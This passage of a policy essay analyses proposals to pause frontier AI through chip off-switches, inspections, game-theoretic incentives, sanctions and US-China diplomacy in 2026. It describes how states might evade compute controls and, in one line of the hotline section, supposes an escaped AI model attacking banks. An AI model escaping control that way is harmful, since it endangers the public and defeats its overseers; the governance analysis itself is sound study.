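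A quieter method is to have an extra key secretly added to the army's chips at the factory. Random inspection is less likely to catch this if the army's chips are a small share of production. Suppose 10,000 of 5 million new chips (0.2%) have the extra key. Inspectors who examine 300 chips from the whole output have only a 45% chance of finding an altered one, and they would need to examine about 1,500 for a 95% chance. If they can sample the army's own chips, where the altered ones are concentrated, a few dozen may be enough. Rivals would therefore have to inspect military sites as well as factories.

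Many of those sites are classified, which gives an army a fourth way to exempt itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with secret sites through managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers, and it can ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of searching them all.

Managed access could work well for checking AI chips. The memory on an H100 loses its contents when the power goes off, so the host could shut down a server, take out its storage drives and wheel it into an empty room. Inspectors could then open the server and look for the component and signs of tampering without learning what it had been computing. They would still learn roughly how many chips the army had and where it kept them, which would help an enemy choose targets.

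Inspectors would also have to reach the site quickly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can delay access to a challenged site until 108 hours after the inspectors land in the country. Chemical traces may last that long, but AI chips can be moved. Ten thousand of them fit in 1,250 ordinary eight-chip servers, and an army with enough trucks could remove many of those in that time. MIRI's draft is better because it allows only 24 hours. The empty racks, power lines and cooling equipment left behind would be suspicious, but they wouldn't prove how many chips had been there.

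Nobody has used challenge inspections in nearly 30 years, so a chip treaty would do better to make most military visits routine, as New START did. If an army declared 50 sites and inspectors visited 18 of them at random each year, each site would have a 36% chance of a visit in one year and a 59% chance over two. No government would have to accuse another to get these visits. Challenge inspections would then be for undeclared sites.

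### Would a state let outsiders stop its army's chips?

None of these past treaties gave outsiders the power to disable a great power's working weapons. A shared licence would come close to giving them that power over any military system that relies on a covered data centre. Even a government that trusted the inspectors might refuse, because the chips could stop working during a war. The current mood among the great powers is another obstacle. The Shenzhen declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), calls state consent a principle of "paramount importance", in a passage warning the International Criminal Court and similar bodies not to abuse their jurisdiction.

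How much a government will resist depends partly on what it believes about superintelligence. Scher argues that superintelligence differs from a nuclear weapon because a misaligned one would kill its owner along with everyone else. Generals who believed this would have little reason to want permission to build one. They might still want to keep the AI systems they already have, and the three replies to the objection are mostly attempts to let them.

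The mildest option is a treaty that covers only training in data centres. Drones, missiles and radars could keep their small processors, which Buterin's switch wouldn't cover anyway, and armies could keep running existing models to analyse intelligence or defend networks. This would remove most of the danger of military systems being switched off in a war. But it would also preserve the military lead of whichever country had the best models when the pause began. Buterin's licence can't block training while allowing other uses, so governments would have to rely on inspectors, and a state could pass off forbidden training as permitted use.

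A second reply is that the stop would be mutual. An army that loses its AI chips is in less danger if its enemy loses them in the same week, just as each superpower could give up missiles when the other did. This keeps the switch intact and formally treats everyone alike, but it hurts the army that relies most on AI, which is probably the American one, and helps any holdout whose chips keep running. A state with a large conventional army could also abuse the switch if every key holder had to sign and it had influence over one of them. Shortly before an invasion, it could have that key holder refuse to sign, and both sides would lose their AI systems within a week. Requiring only four of five signatures would force the attacker to win over two key holders, but wouldn't rule this out.

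The third reply is to allow each country a small military reserve of chips outside the switch. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly allows each member to keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection against chemical attack, under inspection. A chip treaty could set a declared quota, perhaps 1,000 H100-equivalents per country, require a numbered seal on each chip, and allow a replacement only after inspectors had seen the broken chip destroyed. These chips would be made without the off-switch component, so the key holders would never have to issue a special licence for an army.

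A thousand chips are enough for a lot of defence work. At the speeds assumed earlier for 100,000 chips, they could run about 5,000 copies of a model at once. They could also reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, or in nine and a half months if slow links kept them in separate groups of 100. If 20 countries each had such a reserve, they would hold 20,000 chips in total, or 0.1% of the world's stock in May. That is well within the 1 to 10% of compute that Buterin's pause leaves running.

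The size of the quota, and whether it is the same for everyone, would matter more for evenness than for the total. After a 99% cut to the 20 million chips, different rules would leave the two leading countries with these numbers of H100-equivalents:

| Military reserve | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,000 | 20,000 | 7.2:1 |
| 1,000 chips each | 145,000 | 21,000 | 6.9:1 |
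| 20,000 chips each | 164,000 | 40,000 | 4.1:1 |
| 1% of each country's original chips | 288,000 | 40,000 | 7.2:1 |

An equal reserve narrows the American advantage, while a proportional one preserves it and doubles what both countries have left. The Pentagon would presumably ask for a proportional reserve and China for a large equal one. Small countries would gain most from an equal reserve if they could afford the chips. A proportional reserve would give almost nothing to a country that starts with few chips.

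Any reserve also makes cheating easier to hide. An army with a legal site for 1,000 chips has a reason to buy spare parts, train technicians and build a power supply, all of which could also serve an illegal site. A quota of 20,000 would be much worse, because those chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half, before inspectors with a 24-hour deadline could do much about it. If governments allow a reserve, they should keep it near the low end and fix the number before anyone builds the switch, since every army will find reasons to ask for more once a stop looks likely.

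## What could bring states to join and comply?

Even a treaty without military exemptions binds only the countries that sign it, and only while they comply. Each government will compare what it gets by stopping with what it might get by continuing to race. Its choice will depend on what it expects its rivals to do and how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is.

### Two games

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, must each decide whether to stop or to race towards superintelligence. These invented numbers show what each outcome is worth to A, and B's are the mirror image:

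| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 6 | 0 |
| A races | 10 | 3 |

If B stops, A gets 10 by racing and 6 by stopping. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and nothing by stopping. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 3, when they could both have stopped and got 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because A would race even if it were certain that B had stopped.

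The table assumes that winning is safe. Suppose instead that a superintelligence built by either country has a probability r of causing a catastrophe in both, which each government counts as −90. Racing alone is then worth 10(1 − r) − 90r, or 10 − 100r. Once r is above 4%, racing alone is worth less than the 6 from stopping together. A would now stop if it were sure that B would stop, but would still race if it expected B to race. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

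How sure A has to be depends on the risk it sees:

| Risk of catastrophe | Value of racing alone | Value of stopping together | How sure A must be that B will stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 | Certainty isn't enough |
| 5% | 5 | 6 | 74% |
| 10% | 0 | 6 | 31% |
| 20% | −10 | 6 | 13% |

At a 20% risk, even a very suspicious government should take the chance, because it faces most of the danger whether or not it joins the race. If it also thought that a second racer would raise the risk from 20% to 23%, it would do better to stop, regardless of what B did.

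A government that expects to control superintelligence and use it to dominate its rivals is in a prisoner's dilemma. One that agrees with MIRI that nobody could control it is in a stag hunt, or may even have reason to stop alone. The size of the prize also matters. If racing alone were worth 60 instead of 10, A would prefer stopping together only if it put the risk above 36%.

The two governments may also disagree about the risk, and so about which game they are in. If A puts the risk at 20% and B puts it at zero, B will race, and A will race too once it realises this. Convincing one government of the danger therefore achieves little unless the other is also convinced and each can tell that the other is.

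### When cheating doesn't pay

After signing, each government can still cheat in secret. Suppose others catch a cheating country with probability d, and the country gains G if they don't and loses L if they do. Its expected gain from cheating is (1 − d)G − dL, which is negative when d is greater than G/(G + L).

In the first table, racing alone is worth 4 more than stopping together, so G is 4. Suppose L is 6, with 3 coming from the rival racing again, which lowers A from 6 to 3, and 3 from penalties. Cheating then leaves a state worse off on average if the chance of being caught is above 40% (4/10). Without the penalties, the chance would have to be above 57% (4/7).

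If the secret project would give the cheater a decisive lead, raising G to 54, the required chance of detection rises to 90% (54/60). To keep it at 40%, the treaty would have to raise the loss from 6 to 81, and sanctions that severe are hard to imagine. Better detection seems more realistic. Three independent methods, each with a 54% chance of catching the cheater, would together reach 90%. The methods probably wouldn't be fully independent, though, because a government that hides a site well from satellites is likely to choose its staff carefully too.

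Only discoveries made before a project succeeds count towards d, because afterwards the cheater may be too strong to punish. False accusations also weaken the incentive to comply. If inspectors accused honest countries of cheating 10% of the time, and those countries suffered the full penalty, the 40% threshold would rise to 46%.

Fear of the technology also makes cheating less attractive. If a potential cheater believes there is a 20% risk of catastrophe, its gain from a decisive lead falls from 54 to 24, and an 80% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Weaker inspections can therefore deter a government that shares the fear, but its rivals can't confirm what it believes and may demand stronger ones anyway.

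### Winning first

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner suggests that the United States and its allies wait until they have a clear lead before seeking an agreement. They would then offer rivals a share of AI's peaceful benefits, and promise not to interfere with the rivals' governments, in exchange for the rivals giving up their own projects.

The plan needs no trust beforehand, and China would be asked to sign only when it had no better choice. A comfortable lead would also give the Americans some months to work on safety, which they wouldn't have in a close race. If every treaty is going to fail, this plan may be the best use of an American lead.

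But it makes every other agreement harder. If Beijing believes that the winner will dictate terms, the prize for winning, and so for cheating, is closer to 54 than to 4. China would also have no way to hold the winner to its promises, so it might prefer to steal the leading models or attack the data centres while it still can. Both countries also run the risks of a race until somebody wins.

### Threatening China's chip supply

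In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) assume that China won't accept a deal that keeps it in second place permanently. They want the United States to be ready to throttle China's trade in AI chips, and to use that threat to make refusing a mutual slowdown worse for China than agreeing to one.

The threat gives states some reason to comply, because a country short of chips falls further behind every year. Suppose China's compute would normally grow 2.5-fold a year, and throttling cut this to 1.5-fold. After two years, China would have 36% of the compute it would otherwise have had. Its own factories couldn't quickly replace the loss, because Huawei produces far less than Nvidia.

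The United States has already carried out part of this threat, however. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The best Nvidia chip that China can still buy under licence is the second-tier H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had placed few orders even for that, as it tries to build its own chips. Threatening to stop these sales would therefore put little pressure on China. The United States could offer more by promising to loosen the existing limits in return for a verified slowdown.

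China would have to believe the American promise to lift the limits when it signs. It may not, because American officials defend the limits as a way to stay ahead, and a government with that aim has no reason to lift them. China can also retaliate. In 2025 it answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and American supplies fell (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The two governments still haven't settled that dispute.

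Aschenbrenner would also deny China chips, and in its early months his plan might look the same to Beijing as Goldstein and Salib's. But once China agrees to a deal, Goldstein and Salib's argument requires the United States to slow down too, and to accept terms under which China could catch up. That seems to rule out equal percentage cuts, which would leave the American lead in place.

### A coalition against holdouts

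MIRI wants to make sure that countries that refuse to join can't build superintelligence without the members' help. It argues that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Members would also monitor their own data centres so that outsiders couldn't rent compute there for forbidden work.

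The coalition would offer members supervised access to its computing clusters for useful applications, and richer members would help pay for inspections in poorer ones. Outsiders would lose access to chips, chip-making machines and some raw materials. Members could also ban imports of outsiders' AI services. One reason for a ban is that companies that skip safety rules could otherwise undercut their competitors, who would then have a reason to lobby against joining.

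The restrictions would apply to people wherever they worked, so a researcher who moved to a non-member state to continue banned work would risk arrest by any member. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research. If a state still came close to building superintelligence, members would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

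Denying new chips to holdouts could work well against a country with few chips, but much less well against one that already has many. A holdout with 1% of the world's stock in May 2026 would own 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two weeks. MIRI expects old chips to wear out, but if a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, 118,000 would still work after five years. MIRI therefore considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join, under economic pressure if necessary.

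MIRI's historical examples are North Korea, which built a bomb despite sanctions, and Iran, whose nuclear programme other states have repeatedly sabotaged. By MIRI's own reasoning, the world couldn't live with even one rogue superintelligence, as it has with a North Korean bomb. Iran shows how far the last steps can go, since the United States has been at war with it this year and far fewer ships have used the Strait of Hormuz since the war began.

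MIRI admits that a pause that doesn't include every country can't remove the risk completely. It also describes how enforcement could fail. A state may race to build superintelligence if it thinks it can finish before anybody stops it, and members that doubt they can stop it may leave the agreement and race as well. The stag hunt has the same problem, because a hunter who suspects that another will leave to chase a hare has reason to do the same.

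The coalition's members, unlike Aschenbrenner's allies, would give up superintelligence themselves before asking others to, which makes their demands easier to accept. But the plan depends on the United States and China having already agreed, so it only addresses how to deal with other states.

### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way for rivals to restrain each other without a treaty. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, they would sabotage its project. They could begin with spies and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then damage the power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. The prospect of sabotage would deter every country from trying.

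In the compliance condition, sabotage raises the loss and removes most of the gain, because a project that rivals wreck in time yields nothing. It doesn't require a signed agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues think something like this balance already exists, and that states should make it more stable by agreeing on how they would escalate and by keeping data centres away from cities.

A strong objection to Aschenbrenner's plan is that it requires rivals to do nothing while the United States builds a lead they couldn't later overcome. A nuclear-armed state that agreed with him about what was at stake would have good reason to act before then.

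Critics doubt that the nuclear analogy holds. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states can't watch AI progress as clearly as missile launches and can't be confident that sabotage would succeed. RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised similar doubts in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). In the Cold War, each side promised to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas a state sabotaging a rival's AI would have to strike first, based on an estimate of what the rival's software might soon be able to do.

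Suppose a government thinks a rival's superintelligence would do it 100 units of harm and that a strike would do it 20. It should attack once it thinks the chance that the rival is about to succeed is above 20%. A government that struck at that point would be wrong about four times in five, even if its estimates were perfectly accurate on average. The rival, knowing the threshold is so low, would move its chips underground or spread them between sites, which would make the estimates worse.

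Deterrence plausibly doesn't need certainty, since even a fair chance of losing a $50 billion data centre would make a government more careful. The danger of sabotage might also push rivals towards inspections, which would let them prove they had nothing worth attacking. But the threat alone doesn't slow everyone evenly. Each country could keep advancing until its rivals became alarmed, and only states able to carry out an attack could use the threat to restrain others.

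### Rewards and trade limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more encouraging model. It made countries phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The treaty banned members from trading those chemicals with countries that stayed outside. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a fund that richer countries paid into. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had agreed on the fund.

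Limits on trade with non-members put more pressure on countries to join as membership grows. In an invented example, joining an AI treaty costs a country 4 units, and staying outside costs 0.1 units in lost trade for every 1% of the AI market inside the treaty. Joining is the better choice once members have more than 40% of the market. If the treaty also offers a reward worth 2 units, the threshold falls to 20%. The United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute, so if both joined, most other countries would have good reason to follow.

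The ozone treaty was easier, partly because industry was finding affordable substitutes for the banned chemicals and a country that cheated gained some cheap refrigerant but no power over its neighbours. Cheating was also unusually easy to detect, because the banned gases show up in the atmosphere, where a hidden cluster of AI chips leaves no comparable trace. When factories in eastern China secretly made a banned gas in the 2010s, scientists measured the extra gas in the air and traced it to the region, and emissions fell after the authorities acted.

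Customs officers can't stop a foreign AI service the way they can stop a shipment of refrigerators, because the service arrives over the internet. Treaty members could forbid their companies to pay for it, which would stop most large customers, but probably not people using a free open-weight model.

Aschenbrenner also proposes rewards, but only after the United States has won the AI race. Under the Montreal Protocol, poorer countries received money while they were cutting back on ozone-depleting chemicals, and could stop cutting if the money stopped. An AI treaty could copy this by giving members computing time or medical applications in instalments. That may well be enough for smaller countries, but it is less likely to satisfy China, which wants to build leading AI companies of its own.

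### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Slowing AI development became a mainstream political idea in September 2026. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a letter asking the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman also called for a coordinated slowdown, and told *Fortune* that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Goldstein and Salib list the leader of Elon Musk's xAI among those who wanted to slow down.

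The US and Chinese governments both rejected the idea within two days, as Forlini reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and described a prisoner's dilemma when he added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The same day, Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would get in the way of sound global governance.

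Amodei's letter also repeated his view that the United States shouldn't sell advanced chips to China. Forlini quotes Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, who considered the letter self-serving and conveniently timed, since Chinese models were closing the gap. The suspicion is understandable, because an American company that is ahead would benefit from a slowdown that preserved its lead, even if its warnings were sincere. An offer that required a visible sacrifice from the American side, such as postponing a large training run while Chinese inspectors watched, would be harder to dismiss.

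Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month and agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". China's commerce ministry had already described a conversation during that month's trade talks as the first on AI, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. The next exchange was due in November.

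Bessent set out his aims for the dialogue on 10 November. The two sides would compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep people in command of them, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A second ChinaTechNews report, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), noted that nothing on this agenda committed either country to slow down.

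### Did the November talks happen?

The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the new dialogue. Two days before the presidents met, no date had been set for one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, an article in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next exchange as planned for that month. Officials may have met privately, or may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange.

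The results in Shenzhen were limited. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). On the same day, he said he wouldn't allow strong regulations that tried to control the technology. According to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but the account includes no mechanism for either.

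The most specific result was one Bessent reported the next day, when he said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This principle is worth having and goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It would also let both armies run as many AI chips as they liked, as long as a person approved the attack.

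In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government can consistently want to avoid an accidental war and still expect to gain by racing.

### What China proposes

China has made its own proposals for governing AI, so it isn't simply a country that has to be persuaded. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for human control of AI, risk-based testing, and an equal right for all countries to develop the technology, and opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, whereas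 Trump told the Shenzhen summit in November that he opposed global rules that might stifle AI.

Two weeks after his remark about fear-mongering, Guo said China wanted a fair system of global governance centred on the United Nations and was ready to keep talking to the United States (reported by Xinhua's Japanese service). He therefore objected more to the American argument for slowing down, and perhaps to who was making it, than to international rules.

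These proposals fit some routes to a treaty much better than others. Help for poorer countries and a role for the United Nations would suit a treaty like the Montreal Protocol. Throttling is the kind of pressure that China's initiative opposes. MIRI's import bans would raise the same objection if China were outside the coalition, though perhaps not if China had helped to write the rules.

The Chinese proposals set no compute cap and give foreign inspectors no right to enter Chinese data centres. Calls for equal development may conflict with a cap, because a country that is behind will want to add compute before it accepts a limit. American negotiators could test how serious China is by offering it an equal part in setting the standards if it declares its largest clusters, though the American government hasn't yet offered to declare its own.

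### From a hotline to a verified limit

An incident channel lets one government warn another that something has gone wrong. For example, if an American model escaped and began attacking Chinese banks, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the attack wasn't deliberate. Preventing that misunderstanding could save many lives. But the calling government decides what to reveal, and it calls only after the incident.

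Even this limited step still lacks basic details. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for a call. EconoTimes adds that the public plans don't specify who would answer it or what either side should do next. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

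A verified limit requires much more than a hotline. The two governments have to choose a number, agree on what counts towards it, declare the chips they already have, let inspectors check the declaration, and settle in advance what happens to a cheater. A hotline can make each side a little more confident that the other wants to avoid disaster, which helps in a stag hunt. It changes very little in a prisoner's dilemma, because it doesn't raise the chance of catching a secret project or the penalty for starting one.

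The Cold War suggests that rival states can take a long time to get from a first agreement to inspections. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, and began inspecting each other's missile sites only in 1988. AI is moving too fast for negotiators to wait 25 years, but they at least have the Cold War treaties to copy.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the two governments first need a habit of talking. Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom EconoTimes also quotes, would begin with technical information that gives away no sensitive details. The Caixin article suggests that the next talks cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since a warning channel is useful only after release. The two sides could then exchange lists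 of their largest data centres and let inspectors visit one in each country as a trial. The visits would not slow either side down, but they would give both governments their first real evidence of how likely they were to catch cheating.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could set a date for the dialogue there and agree on a short list of incidents that require a call, without either country having to give up any chips.

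## Would a central kill switch provoke resistance?

A central kill switch could provoke resistance before it is built. Whoever controlled it could use the threat of stopping a country's AI chips to demand concessions, and that threat would grow as more hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on the chips. A government worried about this can refuse to sign, but it may also build its own chips, stockpile old ones or speed up its research, and the best time to do so is before the switch exists. Each of these weakens the eventual switch, so a badly designed proposal could leave AI harder to slow than before.

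Ansari expects states that import chips to resist remote disablement because it would give lopsided power to the few states that produce chips, above all the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency is an imperfect precedent, since it works with its members' consent and can't turn off a reactor remotely. Ansari notes that even FlexHEG's designers doubt that fully automatic checks inside the chip are feasible, partly because states would see them as violating their sovereignty.

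Buterin's shared licence is meant to avoid provoking resistance, because nobody can use it against one country alone. No government has tried anything like it. The nearest real case is the dispute over American plans to track exported chips, which involve a milder device controlled by a single state.

### The dispute over tracked chips

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters of advanced American chips verify where the chips are. The bill is meant to catch smuggling to China. It doesn't require an off switch, but Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* pointed out that it leaves room for one later. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the bill, the Commerce Secretary would have a year to study further mechanisms, such as tamper prevention and checks on what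 a chip is computing, and could then require them within another two years.

In April 2025, the US Commerce Department began to require export licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for Chinese data centres to comply with export controls. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). In July, after the United States had lifted the restrictions, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a back door, meaning a hidden way in for outsiders, PC Gamer reported. The regulator demanded documents about it. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* describes the alleged back door as one that could work as a remote kill switch.

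In August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which rejects both the Chinese allegation and the American proposals. He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's own people had told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. They never put this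 in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The bill is not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to add it to the annual defence bill, the last approval the plan needed. The current version would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congress had not released the full defence package by 4 December, so the provisions on further mechanisms may have changed.

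On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software, Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It monitors more than 100,000 chips, or about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia presents it as a monitoring tool, and nothing in the announcement indicates that it can turn a chip off.

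### Did the suspicion drive China to its own chips?

The summons came two months after the bill, so Washington's talk of tracking may well have added to Beijing's suspicion. It is much harder to show that this suspicion pushed China towards domestic chips. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had banned exports of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China since September 2022. That was nearly three years before the summons, and China was already investing heavily in its own chipmaking with the stated aim of relying less on foreign suppliers. A country that can't buy the best chips has reason to make its own, whether or not the ones it can buy contain a switch.

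The timing of the summons suggests another motive. Chinese companies had just regained legal access to the H20, so Chinese chipmakers faced new competition. A security warning would have helped steer buyers towards domestic suppliers even if officials weren't sure the chip had a back door.

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a stronger chip than the H20. In January, Beijing let three of the country's largest technology companies buy it, according to Reuters reporting in the Washington Examiner, which describes the government as balancing its need for AI against domestic development. Fear of a switch wasn't strong enough to stop Beijing from approving the purchases. Chinese officials may not have been convinced that Americans could turn off Nvidia's chips, or they may have wanted the computing power badly enough to accept the risk. Nvidia has since stopped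 selling the H200 to China, though it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

Buyers without a domestic alternative have reacted differently. International Computer Concepts, an American dealer with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that it would readily adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get chips. It was more worried about new American licensing rules, which cover exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil and might slow sales to honest customers. One dealer is weak evidence, but its reasoning is probably common, because a customer that has to choose between a tracked chip and no chip will usually take the tracked one.

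The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, even argues that tracking would reduce demand for Chinese chips. Without tracking, the fund says, officials must choose between broad export limits, which send buyers to Chinese suppliers, and looser limits, which let smugglers divert more chips; with it, American companies could export more. This argument is reasonable for Malaysia or Brazil but weaker for China, because the same defence package would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips there for at least 18 months and restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making machines. Beijing had already denounced the three measures together in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If all three become law at once, it will be even harder to tell how tracking alone affects Chinese behaviour.

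The dispute shows that a government may object to a switch before anyone has built one, and may use the objection to support a policy it already had. It doesn't show that a switch by itself would cause a country to build a separate chip supply. In a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues, which Ansari discusses, very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's own innovation, while very loose ones let the rival get around the controls. But those controls deny chips to the rival, and a switch that leaves chips on sale and running in ordinary years would deny much less.

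A separate Chinese chip supply, whatever caused it, matters to a global switch because if Chinese factories left the switch out, China could own most of the chips still running after a stop. Ansari warns that hardware controls depend on chipmaking staying concentrated in a few places. Once chipmaking has spread, a treaty needs the consent of every country with a good chip factory, and the Chinese government would have to order its manufacturers to fit the switch.

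### Is any off switch a security hole?

Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without government controls, but its security argument deserves an answer. It compares a built-in kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for a customer's parking brake. Nvidia's chips are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so anyone who hijacked the switch could do great harm. Nvidia also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with a government backdoor that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it, and the mere existence of the backdoor made users distrust it.

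The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raises the same objection to the much milder Chip Security Act. A location check needs code that outsiders can contact and that has some authority over the chip, which gives attackers a new target.

Several of these complaints don't apply to Buterin's licence. Nvidia's statement is largely about secret back doors, and a treaty switch would be public. Its makers could publish the design so that rival governments and independent researchers could look for flaws before production. The component also has no remote stop command for a hacker to send. If the law defined industrial AI hardware carefully, the switch wouldn't go into the processors of cars or CT scanners.

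AI hardware already has single points of failure. Anyone who stole Nvidia's signing key could produce malicious firmware that an H100 would accept, but would still have to get owners to install it. Buterin's scheme, by contrast, would make every owner depend on a fresh signature every week.

The engineers are right about that dependence. With an ordinary flaw, an attacker has to reach each victim, but an attacker who blocks one necessary signature can stop every covered chip in the world. A mistake in the component's circuits would be just as widespread. Open designs make such a mistake less likely but don't rule it out. If several manufacturers developed the component independently, one error wouldn't affect every chip, but a state determined to get around the switch would have more designs to search for a weakness.

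In 2025, Nvidia distinguished hardwired controls from optional software that customers use with their knowledge and consent. Fleet Intelligence was optional until Nvidia required it for some foreign customers. Those customers still know the software is there, but their consent now means little if refusing it would cut off their supply of chips.

### Getting ready for a stop

Owners can prepare for a stop without building a chip factory, most easily by buying chips before manufacturers start to add the switch. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, growing 2.5-fold a year, and governments announce that all chips made from next year must have the switch. Factories will make 150 more units without it before then. A country that owns 10 units and buys a tenth of new production would normally end the year with 25 of the 250 units without the switch, or 10%. If it buys twice as much, it will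 have 40, or 16% of the compute that would still run after a stop.

Factories can't quickly make more AI chips, so this hoarding would mostly change who holds the old chips, not how many there are. If every country tried it, prices would rise and the richest buyers would get the most chips. A shorter notice period would limit the hoarding. The 180 days that PolicyRisk gives for the Chip Security Act's location requirement would leave time for 57 units instead of 150. Better still, governments could require any chip sold after the announcement to later be fitted with the component, put in sealed storage or scrapped. Buyers would then have much less reason to hurry if they believed inspectors could find the chips.

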